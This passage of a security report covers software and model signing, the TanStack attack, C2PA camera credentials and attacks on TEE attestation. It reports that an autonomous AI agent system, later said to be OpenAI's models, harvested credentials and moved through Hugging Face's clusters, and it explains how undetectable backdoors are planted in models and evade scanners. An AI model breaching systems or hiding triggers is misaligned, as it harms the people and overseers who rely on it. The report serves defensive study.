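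The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 system would have prevented the attack. The project has an interest in promoting its own standard, but the argument is sound in this case because the attackers' code reached the release workflow through the shared cache. It would not hold if attackers got malicious code into the source itself, since an isolated system would still build and sign that code. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they must also trust whoever controls that workflow.

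No level of provenance can show that the code inside a package is what its developers intended. SLSA concedes that a downloader who required the expected builder, repository and workflow would still have accepted the malicious versions. Both release runs failed because a test step caught a problem, but by then the attackers' code had already published the packages. Standard checking tools don't check whether a run succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

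SLSA also recommends independent rebuilding, in which other parties build a package from the same source on their own machines and compare the results. The tainted cache would not have affected their builds, so their copies would have differed from the malicious one. This is practical for much ordinary software. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, were identical when built twice under different conditions. An outsider rebuilding a large model would need the training data and the hardware for a full training run, and small differences in arithmetic could still lead to different weights.

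### Blocking files instead of revoking a key

TanStack had no long-lived certificate to revoke, and banning its identity would also have blocked its genuine releases. The remedy was to identify the bad files, and the OSV entry lists the affected versions of each package. For react-router, for example, the affected range begins at 1.169.5, and the fixed version is 1.169.9.

Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that an outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes. That discovery allowed the maintainers to put warnings on the affected versions within the hour, and npm removed the files later that evening.

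The owner of a hijacked identity can search the transparency log for every file signed under it, but good and bad entries look the same there. TanStack could tell them apart by date, because the last good version of most affected packages was from 15 March. A laboratory that published several models on the day of an intrusion would need its own record of each model's hash, kept somewhere the intruder could not reach. Files that never went through the normal process, such as Mistral's Python package, may not appear in the log under the owner's identity.

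Removing a file from a registry doesn't remove copies elsewhere. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), the public malware record for Mistral's package, appeared at 05:49 UTC on 12 May, after the registry had taken the file down. The record could still help people find leftover copies, and Mistral told its customers to check private mirrors, caches and stored system images. The stolen credentials caused trouble for longer. The attack hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, on 11 May, and outside investigators were searching the company's logs from 1 June. They found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

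For model files, a blocklist works best together with a signature requirement. An attacker can evade a list of hashes by changing a single weight in a malicious model, which changes its hash. But the changed file no longer matches the signed manifest, so a downloader who also requires a valid signature will reject it. Once the attacker loses access to the signing identity, they can't sign new files, so the number of files to block can't grow.

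### Why a hijacked identity matters more for weights

People could find the malicious code in the TanStack packages by inspecting them, because each contained an added file of about 2.3 megabytes that was deliberately hard to read but plainly out of place. Tampering with a model's weights leaves no such visible sign. Google describes a model as "an uninspectable collection of weights", and a tampered one may behave normally until an input contains a particular trigger. This hidden response is called a backdoor. For example, a coding model might write secure programs except when a request contains a certain phrase.

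If attackers signed a model like this during a six-minute intrusion, an outside researcher would be unlikely to notice within half an hour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, attackers can plant backdoors that no practical test would reveal.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. Call the honest model *h*, and let it answer +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". The dishonest company creates a signing key and a matching public key, and adds a step that reads each application *x* in two parts. The main content is a message *m*. The least significant digits, which hardly affect the meaning, are a possible signature *z*. The altered model *h′* then works like this:

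*h′*(*x*) = −*h*(*x*) if *z* is a valid signature on *m*

*h′*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) otherwise

The company can get the model to approve a refused application by signing its main content and writing the signature into the small digits. The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes, but to find even one where *h* and *h′* disagree, it would have to produce a valid signature without the key, which signature schemes are designed to prevent. Seeing a few of the company's doctored applications doesn't help the bank make new ones.

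This protects the company only while the bank can query the model but not look inside it. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a version for image classifiers and placed the signature check beside the network as a separate component. Someone who opened the file could notice it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of randomly chosen functions and then trains a simple classifier on the outputs. The attacker follows this procedure correctly on clean data but chooses the random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. The attacker can then use a key to change an input slightly and get the answer they want. No efficient algorithm without the key can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even given the full weights, the training data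 and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer.

The proof for the random-features model assumes that it is hard to find short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, and the proof for the single-layer model assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network. Nobody has proved either assumption, though much of modern cryptography relies on lattice problems. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. The stronger result covers only two simple kinds of classifier, not large language models, so it shows that undetectable backdoors can exist in principle but not that anyone can hide one in a chatbot's weights.

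Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways of neutralising a backdoor without finding it. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. But the proof takes much more work than the training, and it doesn't help a customer who also relies on the provider's expertise. The customer could train the model a little further, but they show that backdoors based on signatures can survive this. Adding random noise to every input can disrupt the trigger if the customer knows roughly how much the attacker changes an input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

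Whether a backdoor can have cryptographic protection depends on the attacker's access. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can only add bad examples to the training data, so that the model learns the trigger rule from their labels. Such a backdoor can't be protected this way, because a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

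Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance. The result assumes the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which might come from adversarial testing or investigating an incident. It also doesn't cover attackers who control the randomness of training or write to the weights directly.

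Someone who hijacks a laboratory's signing identity belongs in that excluded group. They don't need to influence the laboratory's training, because they can prepare weights elsewhere by any method and sign them with the laboratory's identity.

### Searching for backdoors in practice

Researchers can find many simpler backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, which needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor instead made the model write insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the paper concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier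 model.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to read part of a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the model. On two small language models, the method identified an exact piece of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained eight models specifically to evade it. Some part of each model still ranked the trigger first, but the overall ranking no longer did, so an attacker who knows the method can mislead it.

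Users who can't inspect a model's weights have fewer ways to check it for backdoors. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it as the next input, which made the text drift towards the model's fine-tuning data. They used 20 everyday starting prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, and ran up to ten rounds for each. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, although a single prompt succeeded only 19.2% of the time. If each prompt independently had that chance, at least one of the 20 would succeed about 98.6% of the time (1 − 0.808²⁰). The failure on one model in six suggests that some backdoors are much harder than average to expose this way.

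These tests can give a reason to reject a model, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, draws the same conclusion about a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence, recommending it for sorting suspicious models but not for approving clean ones. Since tests can't rule out tampering, people who download weights have to rely on the signature more than people who download code do.

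### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, intruders had an opportunity to tamper with models on Hugging Face, the main site for distributing them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited weaknesses in the company's data-processing system to run code on one of its machines. From there, an autonomous AI agent system collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know at the time who was behind the attack, but Fortune (2026) later reported that the intruders were OpenAI's models.

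Hugging Face reported that it had "verified" that its software packages and system images were clean. It said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with the models, datasets and applications that its users publish. The second statement is weaker because it depends on how complete the company's logs were and how well its staff searched them, and downloaders had to trust the company on both.

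Signatures from the developers would have let downloaders check for themselves whether a model file had been altered. An intruder with full control of Hugging Face's storage could replace a file but could not sign it as the developer, as long as the developer signed on separate systems. Signing protects only downloaders who verify the signature and know that one should be there, although CoSAI says it completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model. Where signing is optional, an intruder can replace the file and delete its signature, and most people will assume the altered copy is one of the many unsigned models.

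Who signs a file also matters. Sigstore's proposal would let a hub sign models on upload if their developers had not. These signatures would have helped after the breach, because anyone could have compared the current files with log entries from before the intrusion. They would have meant little for models uploaded that weekend, since an intruder inside the hub might have been able to use its signing system, as the attackers did at TanStack. A signature would also not have stopped the dataset that let the intruders in, because whoever uploaded it could have signed it validly under their own name.

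## Nikon's signed fake photograph and revocation in Content Credentials

Cameras that sign their pictures can put a valid signature on a bad file, as TanStack's release process did. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a new Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture without a stolen key. Nikon revoked the certificates of everyone who used the signing feature, but in 2026 an Adobe checking tool still reported the fake's signature as valid. This was largely because of the rules of Content Credentials, the C2PA standard that Nikon had adopted.

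### How a camera signs a picture

In one example from C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera takes a picture and writes a set of statements called assertions. These include details of the camera, a small preview image and hashes of the picture. The camera then lists the assertions in a claim, signs the claim and stores everything inside the JPEG file.

In the specification, an ingredient is an existing file that goes into a new one, such as a picture combined with another. The software that makes the new file should check each ingredient's credentials and copy them into the new file's record. If an ingredient has none, the validator notes that its origin is unknown.

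Nikon brought C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera with firmware 2.00, released on 27 August 2025. According to Nikon, photographers applied through its Nikon Imaging Cloud service and then loaded a certificate onto the camera. The function was officially a beta but open to the public.

### The fake photograph

The weakness was in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several frames into one picture. The photographer can use a raw file (unprocessed sensor data) from the memory card as one of the frames. The camera accepted raw files from any Z6 III, even one without the signing function, and signed the blended result as its own picture.

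Horshack's first demonstration, on 3 September, used a picture taken with a second, unregistered Z6 III. According to Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), he stressed that he had bypassed the cryptography rather than broken it, using an ordinary feature that Nikon had not secured against this use.

Later that month he wrote software that stores any digital image in Nikon's raw format. He used it to get the camera to sign a picture of a pug flying a passenger jet, made with Google's Gemini. The picture came out in two tones because he had not finished the colour conversion. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* shows it next to the report from the online verification tool.

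Repeating this required a registered camera, a raw file from a Z6 III and some programming skill. The camera had to process every fake, so the method was slower than forging with a copied key. But viewers could not detect a fake from its signature, which came from a real camera with a real certificate. A credential that listed the imported file as an ingredient of unknown origin would have warned them. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* proposed that the camera refuse unsigned frames in this mode or stop signing multiple exposures.

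### Nikon's response

PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service. The suspension only stopped more photographers from getting certificates. Later in September, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. It added that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

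Nikon's revocation took away honest photographers' credentials as well as Horshack's. Revoking only his certificate would have dealt with the pug image, but every Z6 III with the signing function had the same flaw from the first day, and another owner might have used it without publishing the result. No cut-off date could therefore have separated safe pictures from doubtful ones. DigiCert also had to revoke its stolen certificates from the day of issue, but the rightful customers had never used them.

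It is also harder for photographers than for software companies to repair the damage. A company can sign an old release again with a new key, because the signature only has to show that the company stands behind the file. If a photographer signs a September picture again in October, the new signature shows that the file existed in October, but not that a camera recorded the scene, which the original signature was meant to show.

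Cameras that stayed offline were another problem, because Nikon Imaging Cloud removes a camera's certificate only when the camera synchronises. A camera that never synchronises keeps its certificate and key and goes on signing. Its signatures are mathematically correct, so the only defence is a validator that checks whether the certificate has been revoked. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the C2PA software kit contains code for this check, but the available tools did not run it by default. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to make it the default. He thought Nikon itself had done everything it could.

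Accounts differ on when the revocation took effect, but September 2025 is a better date than November. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) gives November 2025. However, PetaPixel's September article already reports that Horshack's pictures failed validation when he forced a revocation check, which they would not have done if the certificate had still been in good standing. The paper, dated 23 April 2026, also reports that a tool accepted the signature "over six months" after the revocation. Its date is less than six months after the start of November but about seven months after late September.

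### The camera keys of 2010 and 2011

Canon and Nikon both offered ways to authenticate photographs before C2PA existed, and the Russian software company ElcomSoft defeated both. In 2010 its researcher Dmitry Sklyarov extracted secret keys from Canon cameras that used Canon's Original Data Security system, which attached a keyed hash to each picture. The same key produces and checks the hash, so anyone who has the key can compute a correct hash for an altered picture. In 2011 ElcomSoft extracted the private signing key from Nikon's Image Authentication System and produced doctored pictures that Nikon's own software accepted as originals.

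These thefts did more damage than Horshack's method could, because a forger no longer needed a camera. In one version of Canon's system, all cameras of a model shared the same secret, so rejecting that secret would have discredited every photograph taken with that model.

C2PA's certificates improve on this because the issuer can revoke only the certificate of the camera whose key leaked. This did not help Nikon in 2025 because the fault was in software that all the cameras shared.

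### Which signers a validator accepts

Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) sorts credentials into three grades. A *well-formed* credential follows the format rules. A *valid* credential also has a matching signature made during the certificate's lifetime, and the validator has not found the certificate revoked. A *trusted* credential is valid, and its certificate leads back to an issuer on a list that the validator uses for this purpose.

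C2PA introduced its official trust list with version 2.0 in January 2024. At first the organisation kept the list internally and unofficially. The list now belongs to a conformance programme open to the public, and any certificate authority that meets the programme's certificate policy can join (C2PA, 2025). C2PA has a second list for time-stamping authorities. Users may add issuers of their choice and keep a private "address book" of individual signers they know.

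Each entry on the signers' list can carry a start date and an end date. If C2PA stops trusting a CA from 1 June, pictures with a trusted time-stamp from May remain acceptable, but pictures without one fail because the validator uses the current date instead. This is less disruptive than deleting the CA from the list. But the end date applies to all the CA's customers, and pictures that a thief signed and time-stamped before 1 June also remain acceptable.

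Some validators have not moved to the new list. An older interim list stopped taking entries on 1 January 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative, but the initiative's Verify tool still used it after that date. Tools that use different lists may therefore give different results for the same picture.

### Time-stamps and revocation checks

C2PA encourages signing software to obtain a trusted time-stamp but does not require one. Without one, a credential stops being valid when the certificate expires or is revoked. Cameras in the field often cannot connect to a time-stamping service, so the specification lets software add a stamp later without altering the picture. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates, applies trusted time-stamps and verifies the history of pictures from two of its professional cameras.

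C2PA allows only one time stamp in each signed record, and a validator that finds a valid one there ignores any added later. As a result, a second stamp can't be used to expose a backdated one if a time-stamping authority's key is stolen. Validators also don't have to check whether the authority's certificate has been revoked.

For the signer's certificate, the main tool is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which software asks the issuer's server about one certificate and receives a signed, dated answer. The check can happen at two points:

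1. Before signing, the camera or editing program should ask about its own certificate and store the answer in the file. This is called stapling. Validators must take a stapled answer into account.
2. If the file contains no usable answer, the validator may ask the server itself when somebody opens the picture. It may also choose not to, in which case it records that it skipped the check.

If the issuer offers no way to ask, the validator must treat the certificate as not revoked.

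This example shows how the rules work after an incident like Nikon's. Suppose a news photographer and a forger each own a camera with a one-year certificate, and both cameras sign a picture on 10 September. On 20 September the maker has all the certificates revoked, backdated to the day of issue. An editor opens the two pictures on 15 October, and any time-stamps they carry are genuine. The table applies equally to both pictures.

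| The file contains | No online check | No online check, after the certificate expires | Online check on 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamp and stapled answer | accepted as "not revoked" | accepted | rejected |
| Time-stamp only | accepted, check skipped | accepted | rejected |
| Neither | accepted, check skipped | rejected | rejected |

Every column gives the same result for the photographer's picture and the forger's. An offline validator accepts both, and if a file includes a stapled certificate status, it also reports that the certificate was in good standing on 10 September. Backdating the revocation does not change the stapled status. A forger who signs during the exposure window can therefore obtain genuine evidence that the certificate was good, and a later revocation affects validation of the picture only if the validator checks the certificate's status again.

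A validator that checks revocation online rejects both. In code signing, a time-stamp from before the revocation date protects a file permanently. Under C2PA's online rule, the time-stamp must also fall within the period that the server's response covers. A response fetched on 15 October might cover a week from that day, so a time-stamp from 10 September would be too old, whatever revocation date the issuer chose. Read literally, the rule even rejects an old time-stamped picture whose certificate has never been revoked, which C2PA can hardly have intended.

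C2PA made the online revocation query optional because it can reveal to an observer which picture somebody is looking at. The Content Authenticity Initiative adds that time-stamps let a validator confirm that a signature dates from the certificate's valid period without contacting a server at viewing time. This works for expiry, because the certificate contains its expiry date, but not for revocation, because the validator has to find out whether and when the certificate was revoked to know if the signature came first.

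The specification also bars signing software from using revocation lists. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute the ban to privacy concerns, but the specification gives different reasons: lists take long to download and may be too large to store in a picture. Lists have a privacy advantage, because someone who downloads a CA's entire list reveals an interest in that CA but not in any particular certificate.

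### An independent security analysis

Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, traced what happened to Nikon's revocation, working with Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor and a co-author from the US National Security Agency. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also used formal methods, in which software searches the possible runs of a protocol for any that leave the parties with different beliefs.

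They tested two goals that C2PA sets for itself: a validator should detect changes to the signed record and to the protected parts of the file. They added three goals they regard as essential. The signer and the validator should agree on the time-stamp, validators with the same specification version and trust lists should give the same result, and a validator should detect a change to any part of the file. They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five.

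The time-stamp is added after the camera signs the picture, so the signature cannot cover it and it sits in an unprotected part of the record. Anyone who has the picture can remove the time-stamp, send the same signature to another accepted time-stamping authority and insert the new time-stamp. Validators then display the new date without any sign that it may not be the original.

An honest authority always stamps the present time, so the new date can only be later than the true one, and a forger can't use it to move a fake back to before a revocation. But someone could present last year's picture of a flood as last week's, with a genuine signature from a genuine camera, as long as the certificate has not expired. A stamp from after the expiry date would make the validator reject a genuine picture, although anyone who only wants to discredit a picture can more easily delete its credentials.

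C2PA lets signers include their own claimed signing time in the signed data. A large gap between that time and the time stamp might alert a careful viewer, but validators don't have to check the claimed time. Those that do only confirm that it falls within the certificate's lifetime and is no later than the time stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend putting time-stamped evidence among the signed assertions, where nobody could replace it without breaking the signature.

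The researchers tested Horshack's fake on two validators that had passed the conformance programme. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked over a security flaw. An editor who tried both would not know which to believe, and could not tell from the "invalid" result whether the cause was the revocation or, say, an edit to the file.

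Adobe's tool may not have broken a rule, since the specification allows a validator to skip the online check. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that this gap defeats all five goals, because an attacker with a compromised key can sign any record and any picture. Their argument holds for an attacker who has a key or, like Horshack, a way to make a camera sign, but it does not mean that a stranger can alter somebody else's signed photograph unnoticed.

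A signer may exclude parts of a file from the hash, for example so that a photographer can later remove the location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the GPS position, and the researchers changed it in a signed picture. A validator that had passed the conformance programme displayed the false location without reporting a problem. The researchers would prefer that a new signature record each removal. They also found that a picture from a pilot scheme of the Arizona Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates partly explain such failures. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature that lasts a year is of limited use for them.

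The white paper gives individual examples and doesn't estimate how often validators fail. One failure is still enough to disprove a guarantee, and the specification's rules explain the time-stamp and revocation results. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They also criticise the conformance programme because it depends mostly on companies' own reports, doesn't examine source code or behaviour, and sets no security requirements for validators.

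C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3, dated 5 January 2026, adopted some of the suggestions. It lets software record which version of the specification and which trust list it used, so people can trace some disagreements between validators to their cause. But the specification describes the version number in the signed claim as purely informational. In version 2.3 the online revocation check is still optional, revocation lists are still banned, and the time-stamp is still outside the signed data. The researchers write that version 2.4, which followed in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

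### One key for each picture

Stricter checking would have exposed the fake pug image, but it would also have rejected every authentic picture signed under the revoked certificates. Several designs aim to reduce that loss by having each certificate cover fewer pictures.

Google's Pixel 10 phones sign each picture with a new key that has its own certificate. Google did this for privacy, because if a phone signed all its pictures with one key, anyone could see that an anonymous protest photograph and a signed holiday snapshot came from the same device. Using separate keys also limits the harm from a stolen key. A thief who copies one key gets none of the others, and revoking its certificate affects only one picture. However, an ordinary certificate does not name the file that its key may sign, so the limit of one picture depends on the phone deleting the key after use.

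One-time keys help little if an attacker controls the phone, because the phone will request a new certificate for every fake, just as it does for every real picture. Once somebody discovers the tampering, investigators have to find all the other certificates issued to that phone, and the system was designed to make this hard for outsiders.

Online checks also reveal more about viewers when each certificate covers only one picture, because a query then identifies the picture someone is looking at. A query about a certificate that covers thousands of pictures shows only roughly which photographer's work it is. Revocation lists would avoid this problem, but revoking every certificate from a single tampered phone could add thousands of entries.

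### Certificates for a single signature

Santesson and Housley (2026) take the idea further in *One Signature Certificates*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A signing service generates a key, obtains a certificate for it, signs one document and destroys the key. The certificate contains a hash of the data to be signed, and by issuing it the CA declares that the key is used only for this document. The certificate effectively never expires (its expiry field contains the last second of the year 9999) and cannot be revoked.

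Santesson and Housley argue that most reasons for revocation disappear if the key no longer exists. They report that signing services that use a separate key for each signature have run for years and produced millions of signatures with practically no revocations. In their example, citizens sign their tax declarations online and the tax agency keeps the signed files. If someone successfully disputes a signature, the agency removes that file from its archive without affecting the rest.

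A published photograph has no such archive. Copies spread to websites and phones that the signer does not control, and if the photograph turns out to be fake, nobody can revoke the certificate used to sign it. The draft excludes applications that need to know a certificate's current status. This seems to rule out news photography, where editors would want to know about a discovery like Horshack's. Under C2PA's present rules, a validator would treat these certificates as not revoked because their issuer provides no way to check.

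The design would not have stopped Horshack either, because the CA receives only a hash and can't tell from it whether the picture shows a real scene or a pug in a cockpit. The certificate must contain the hash, so the camera would also need a connection for each picture, or would have to delay signing until it had one.

The draft recommends, but does not require, that validators compare the hash in the certificate with the signed content. If a service fails to destroy a key and a thief finds it, validators that skip the comparison will accept other files signed with it. The draft also makes trust depend entirely on the CA. The certificate's issue date replaces a time-stamp, so a thief with the CA's key could create certificates for any content and any date. The February 2026 version of the draft expired on 30 August, as such drafts do after six months.

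### Revoking a device

*Device-level Revocation of Digital Asset Signing Capabilities* (Rohde, 2026) considers an attacker who owns the phone and physically tampers with it. Disturbing the voltage of the memory chips, for example, may let the attacker take full control of the running system, switch off its security modules and pose as the genuine camera software. The phone then attests that everything is in order and receives certificates for fake pictures.

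In Rohde's scheme, the issuer derives a revocation token from a lasting, anonymised device identifier and places the token in each signing certificate. When someone detects a fake, the issuer looks up the token in the fake's certificate and the identifier it came from, and adds both to a list. The device can then get no more certificates, and validators can flag the pictures it has already signed. Investigators would not have to find each certificate separately, which is the main problem with one-time keys. The scheme would also have helped with Nikon's offline cameras, if validators had consulted the list.

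The scheme works only after someone has recognised a fake, and a careful forger may produce many before that happens. Pictures that the phone took before its owner tampered with it, or before a second owner bought it, would also be flagged unless the list recorded a date. If every camera of a model had a flaw like Nikon's, the whole model would go on the list, and honest photographers would be affected as they were in September 2025.

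Privacy is another problem. If all of a phone's certificates contained the same token, anyone could link that phone's pictures, which would remove the main benefit of one-time keys. If the tokens differed, the issuer would need a secret to link them, and anyone who obtained it could trace photographers.

The list also depends on a reliable link between each certificate request and a physical device. An attacker who could make each attestation report appear to come from a different genuine phone would receive a new certificate after every listing, and the listed phones would belong to other people.

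## Attestation keys extracted from secure processors

Rohde's revocation list depends on a phone's ability to prove which software it is running. Cloud companies use the same technique, remote attestation, to reassure customers about remote servers. AI customers particularly need it because a signature on a model file covers only the file. Someone who downloads a model can check its weights against the signature, but someone who uses it over the internet sees only the answers. The service might run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or keep conversations it promised not to store. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Models to Services* that a customer who buys access through a reseller cannot tell which model is behind it without some additional mechanism.

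Attestation can be trusted as long as the server's key stays secret. In 2025, university researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could bypass attestation with cheap equipment, and in some cases copy the key.

### How a server proves what it runs

Many server processors can run a program, or a whole virtual machine, in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and blocks access by the rest of the computer and by the operator's administrators. Intel's versions are SGX and the newer TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

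Suppose the small laboratory now offers its model as an online service inside a TEE, and a customer wants to check it before sending confidential documents:

1. The customer sends the server a random number.
2. The processor has already hashed the software it loaded when the virtual machine started. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The processor writes the measurement, its firmware version and the random number into a report, and signs the report with an attestation key derived from a secret in the chip.
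4. The customer follows the certificates from that key up to Intel's or AMD's own root key, and checks that the random number is the one just sent.
5. The customer compares the measurement with the one expected for the software that the laboratory has published.

The report can also contain a hash of the certificate that protects the customer's connection, which shows that the connection ends inside the measured machine. To cover the model, the published software has to check the hash of the weights before it loads them. The result is still not evidence of quality, because attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct, as the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes.

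Customers can't add this protection themselves. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that every cryptographic or hardware defence against the provider needs the provider's cooperation. Several large providers offer it. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS were all promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024, and Google announced protected clusters with Nvidia's H100 AI chips in May 2025. Smaller services use dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications inside Intel's TDX.

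### TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM

The three attacks of 2025 all exploit the deterministic memory encryption of Intel and AMD server chips, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who can watch traffic between the processor and memory can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's older chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped that variation on servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte.

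In the WireTap attack, Alex Seto, Daniel Genkin, Christina Garman and others at Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed a device between the processor and memory of a third-generation Intel Xeon server and read the traffic. They reported extracting SGX attestation keys, which let an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without SGX's protection (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

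Jesse De Meulemeester, Jo Van Bulck and colleagues at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, a device that interferes with memory instead of only watching it. KU Leuven says it costs under 50 euros. It gave the team read and write access to SGX-protected memory on the same generation of Xeon. According to Intel, attackers can use either method to target SGX attestation keys. With write access, an attacker could also mislead users without stealing a key, by changing a program after the processor has measured it. The correctly signed report would then describe software that is no longer running.

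Battering RAM also bypasses AMD's defense against BadRAM, a 2024 attack in which the Leuven researchers tricked processors with a memory module that reports a false size. The defense is a check at start-up, and AMD's attestation reports now show whether the processor completed it. Battering RAM starts interfering only after start-up, so the check does not detect it.

TEE.fail, made public in October 2025, extended WireTap to current servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. On a fifth-generation Xeon server, they extracted the provisioning certification key (PCK), which is unique to each machine. Intel certifies the PCK, which in turn certifies the keys that sign individual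 reports. The server had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's checking service rated it "UpToDate".

With the PCK, the researchers certified their own report-signing keys and could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without either protection running. Changing the report-signing keys often, as Google's phones do with one-time keys, would not stop this, because anyone with the PCK can certify new ones.

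The forged reports also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, in which a graphics processor attests to its own state. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation from a graphics processor in a different computer and presented it as their own, alongside the subverted Intel attestation. They did not report stealing an Nvidia key. Two applications built on dstack, one of them a chat interface for language models, passed Nvidia's check while the work ran unprotected. A customer of such a service would have seen a successful check even though the operator could have read their prompts.

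TEE.fail's result against AMD was narrower. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists AMD attestation keys among those TEE.fail extracted, but the researchers' own poster describes the theft of a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor. The attack broke the secrecy the virtual machine is meant to provide, despite AMD's newest countermeasure, which hides encrypted memory from the operator's software. Stealing such a key does not by itself let anyone forge AMD's attestation reports.

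### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks fall outside the protection they offer. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected and leaves that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. Intel recommends an optional integrity check on its newer chips against attacks like Battering RAM, but the check detects altered data, and the TEE.fail and WireTap attacks only read memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption through an update.

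The exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's guards and contracts. It is a poor fit when the customer wants protection from the operator itself. Some blockchain networks, for example, accept any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in TEEs, notes that a report looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage.

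### Extraction without physical access

In 2026 researchers forged AMD's attestation reports using only software. The first of these attacks, Fabricked, came from ETH Zurich. According to Tom's Hardware, it let a malicious operator pass off an altered virtual machine as a trusted one, and AMD published firmware updates in April. Updates can fix this kind of flaw because AMD ties each attestation key to a firmware version.

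The chip starts from a secret root seed, which stands for version 255, and hashes it repeatedly to get a seed for each lower version:

*s*₂₅₄ = *H*(*s*₂₅₅), *s*₂₅₃ = *H*(*s*₂₅₄), and so on

In simplified terms, version 5 of the firmware receives only *s*₅. A thief who exploits a bug in version 5 can hash *s*₅ to get *s*₄ and every older seed, but can't reverse the hash to get *s*₆. Once AMD releases version 6, customers who insist on it will reject everything the thief signs. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes the company's similar process, in which operators install the repaired components and customers can then require proof that they're installed.

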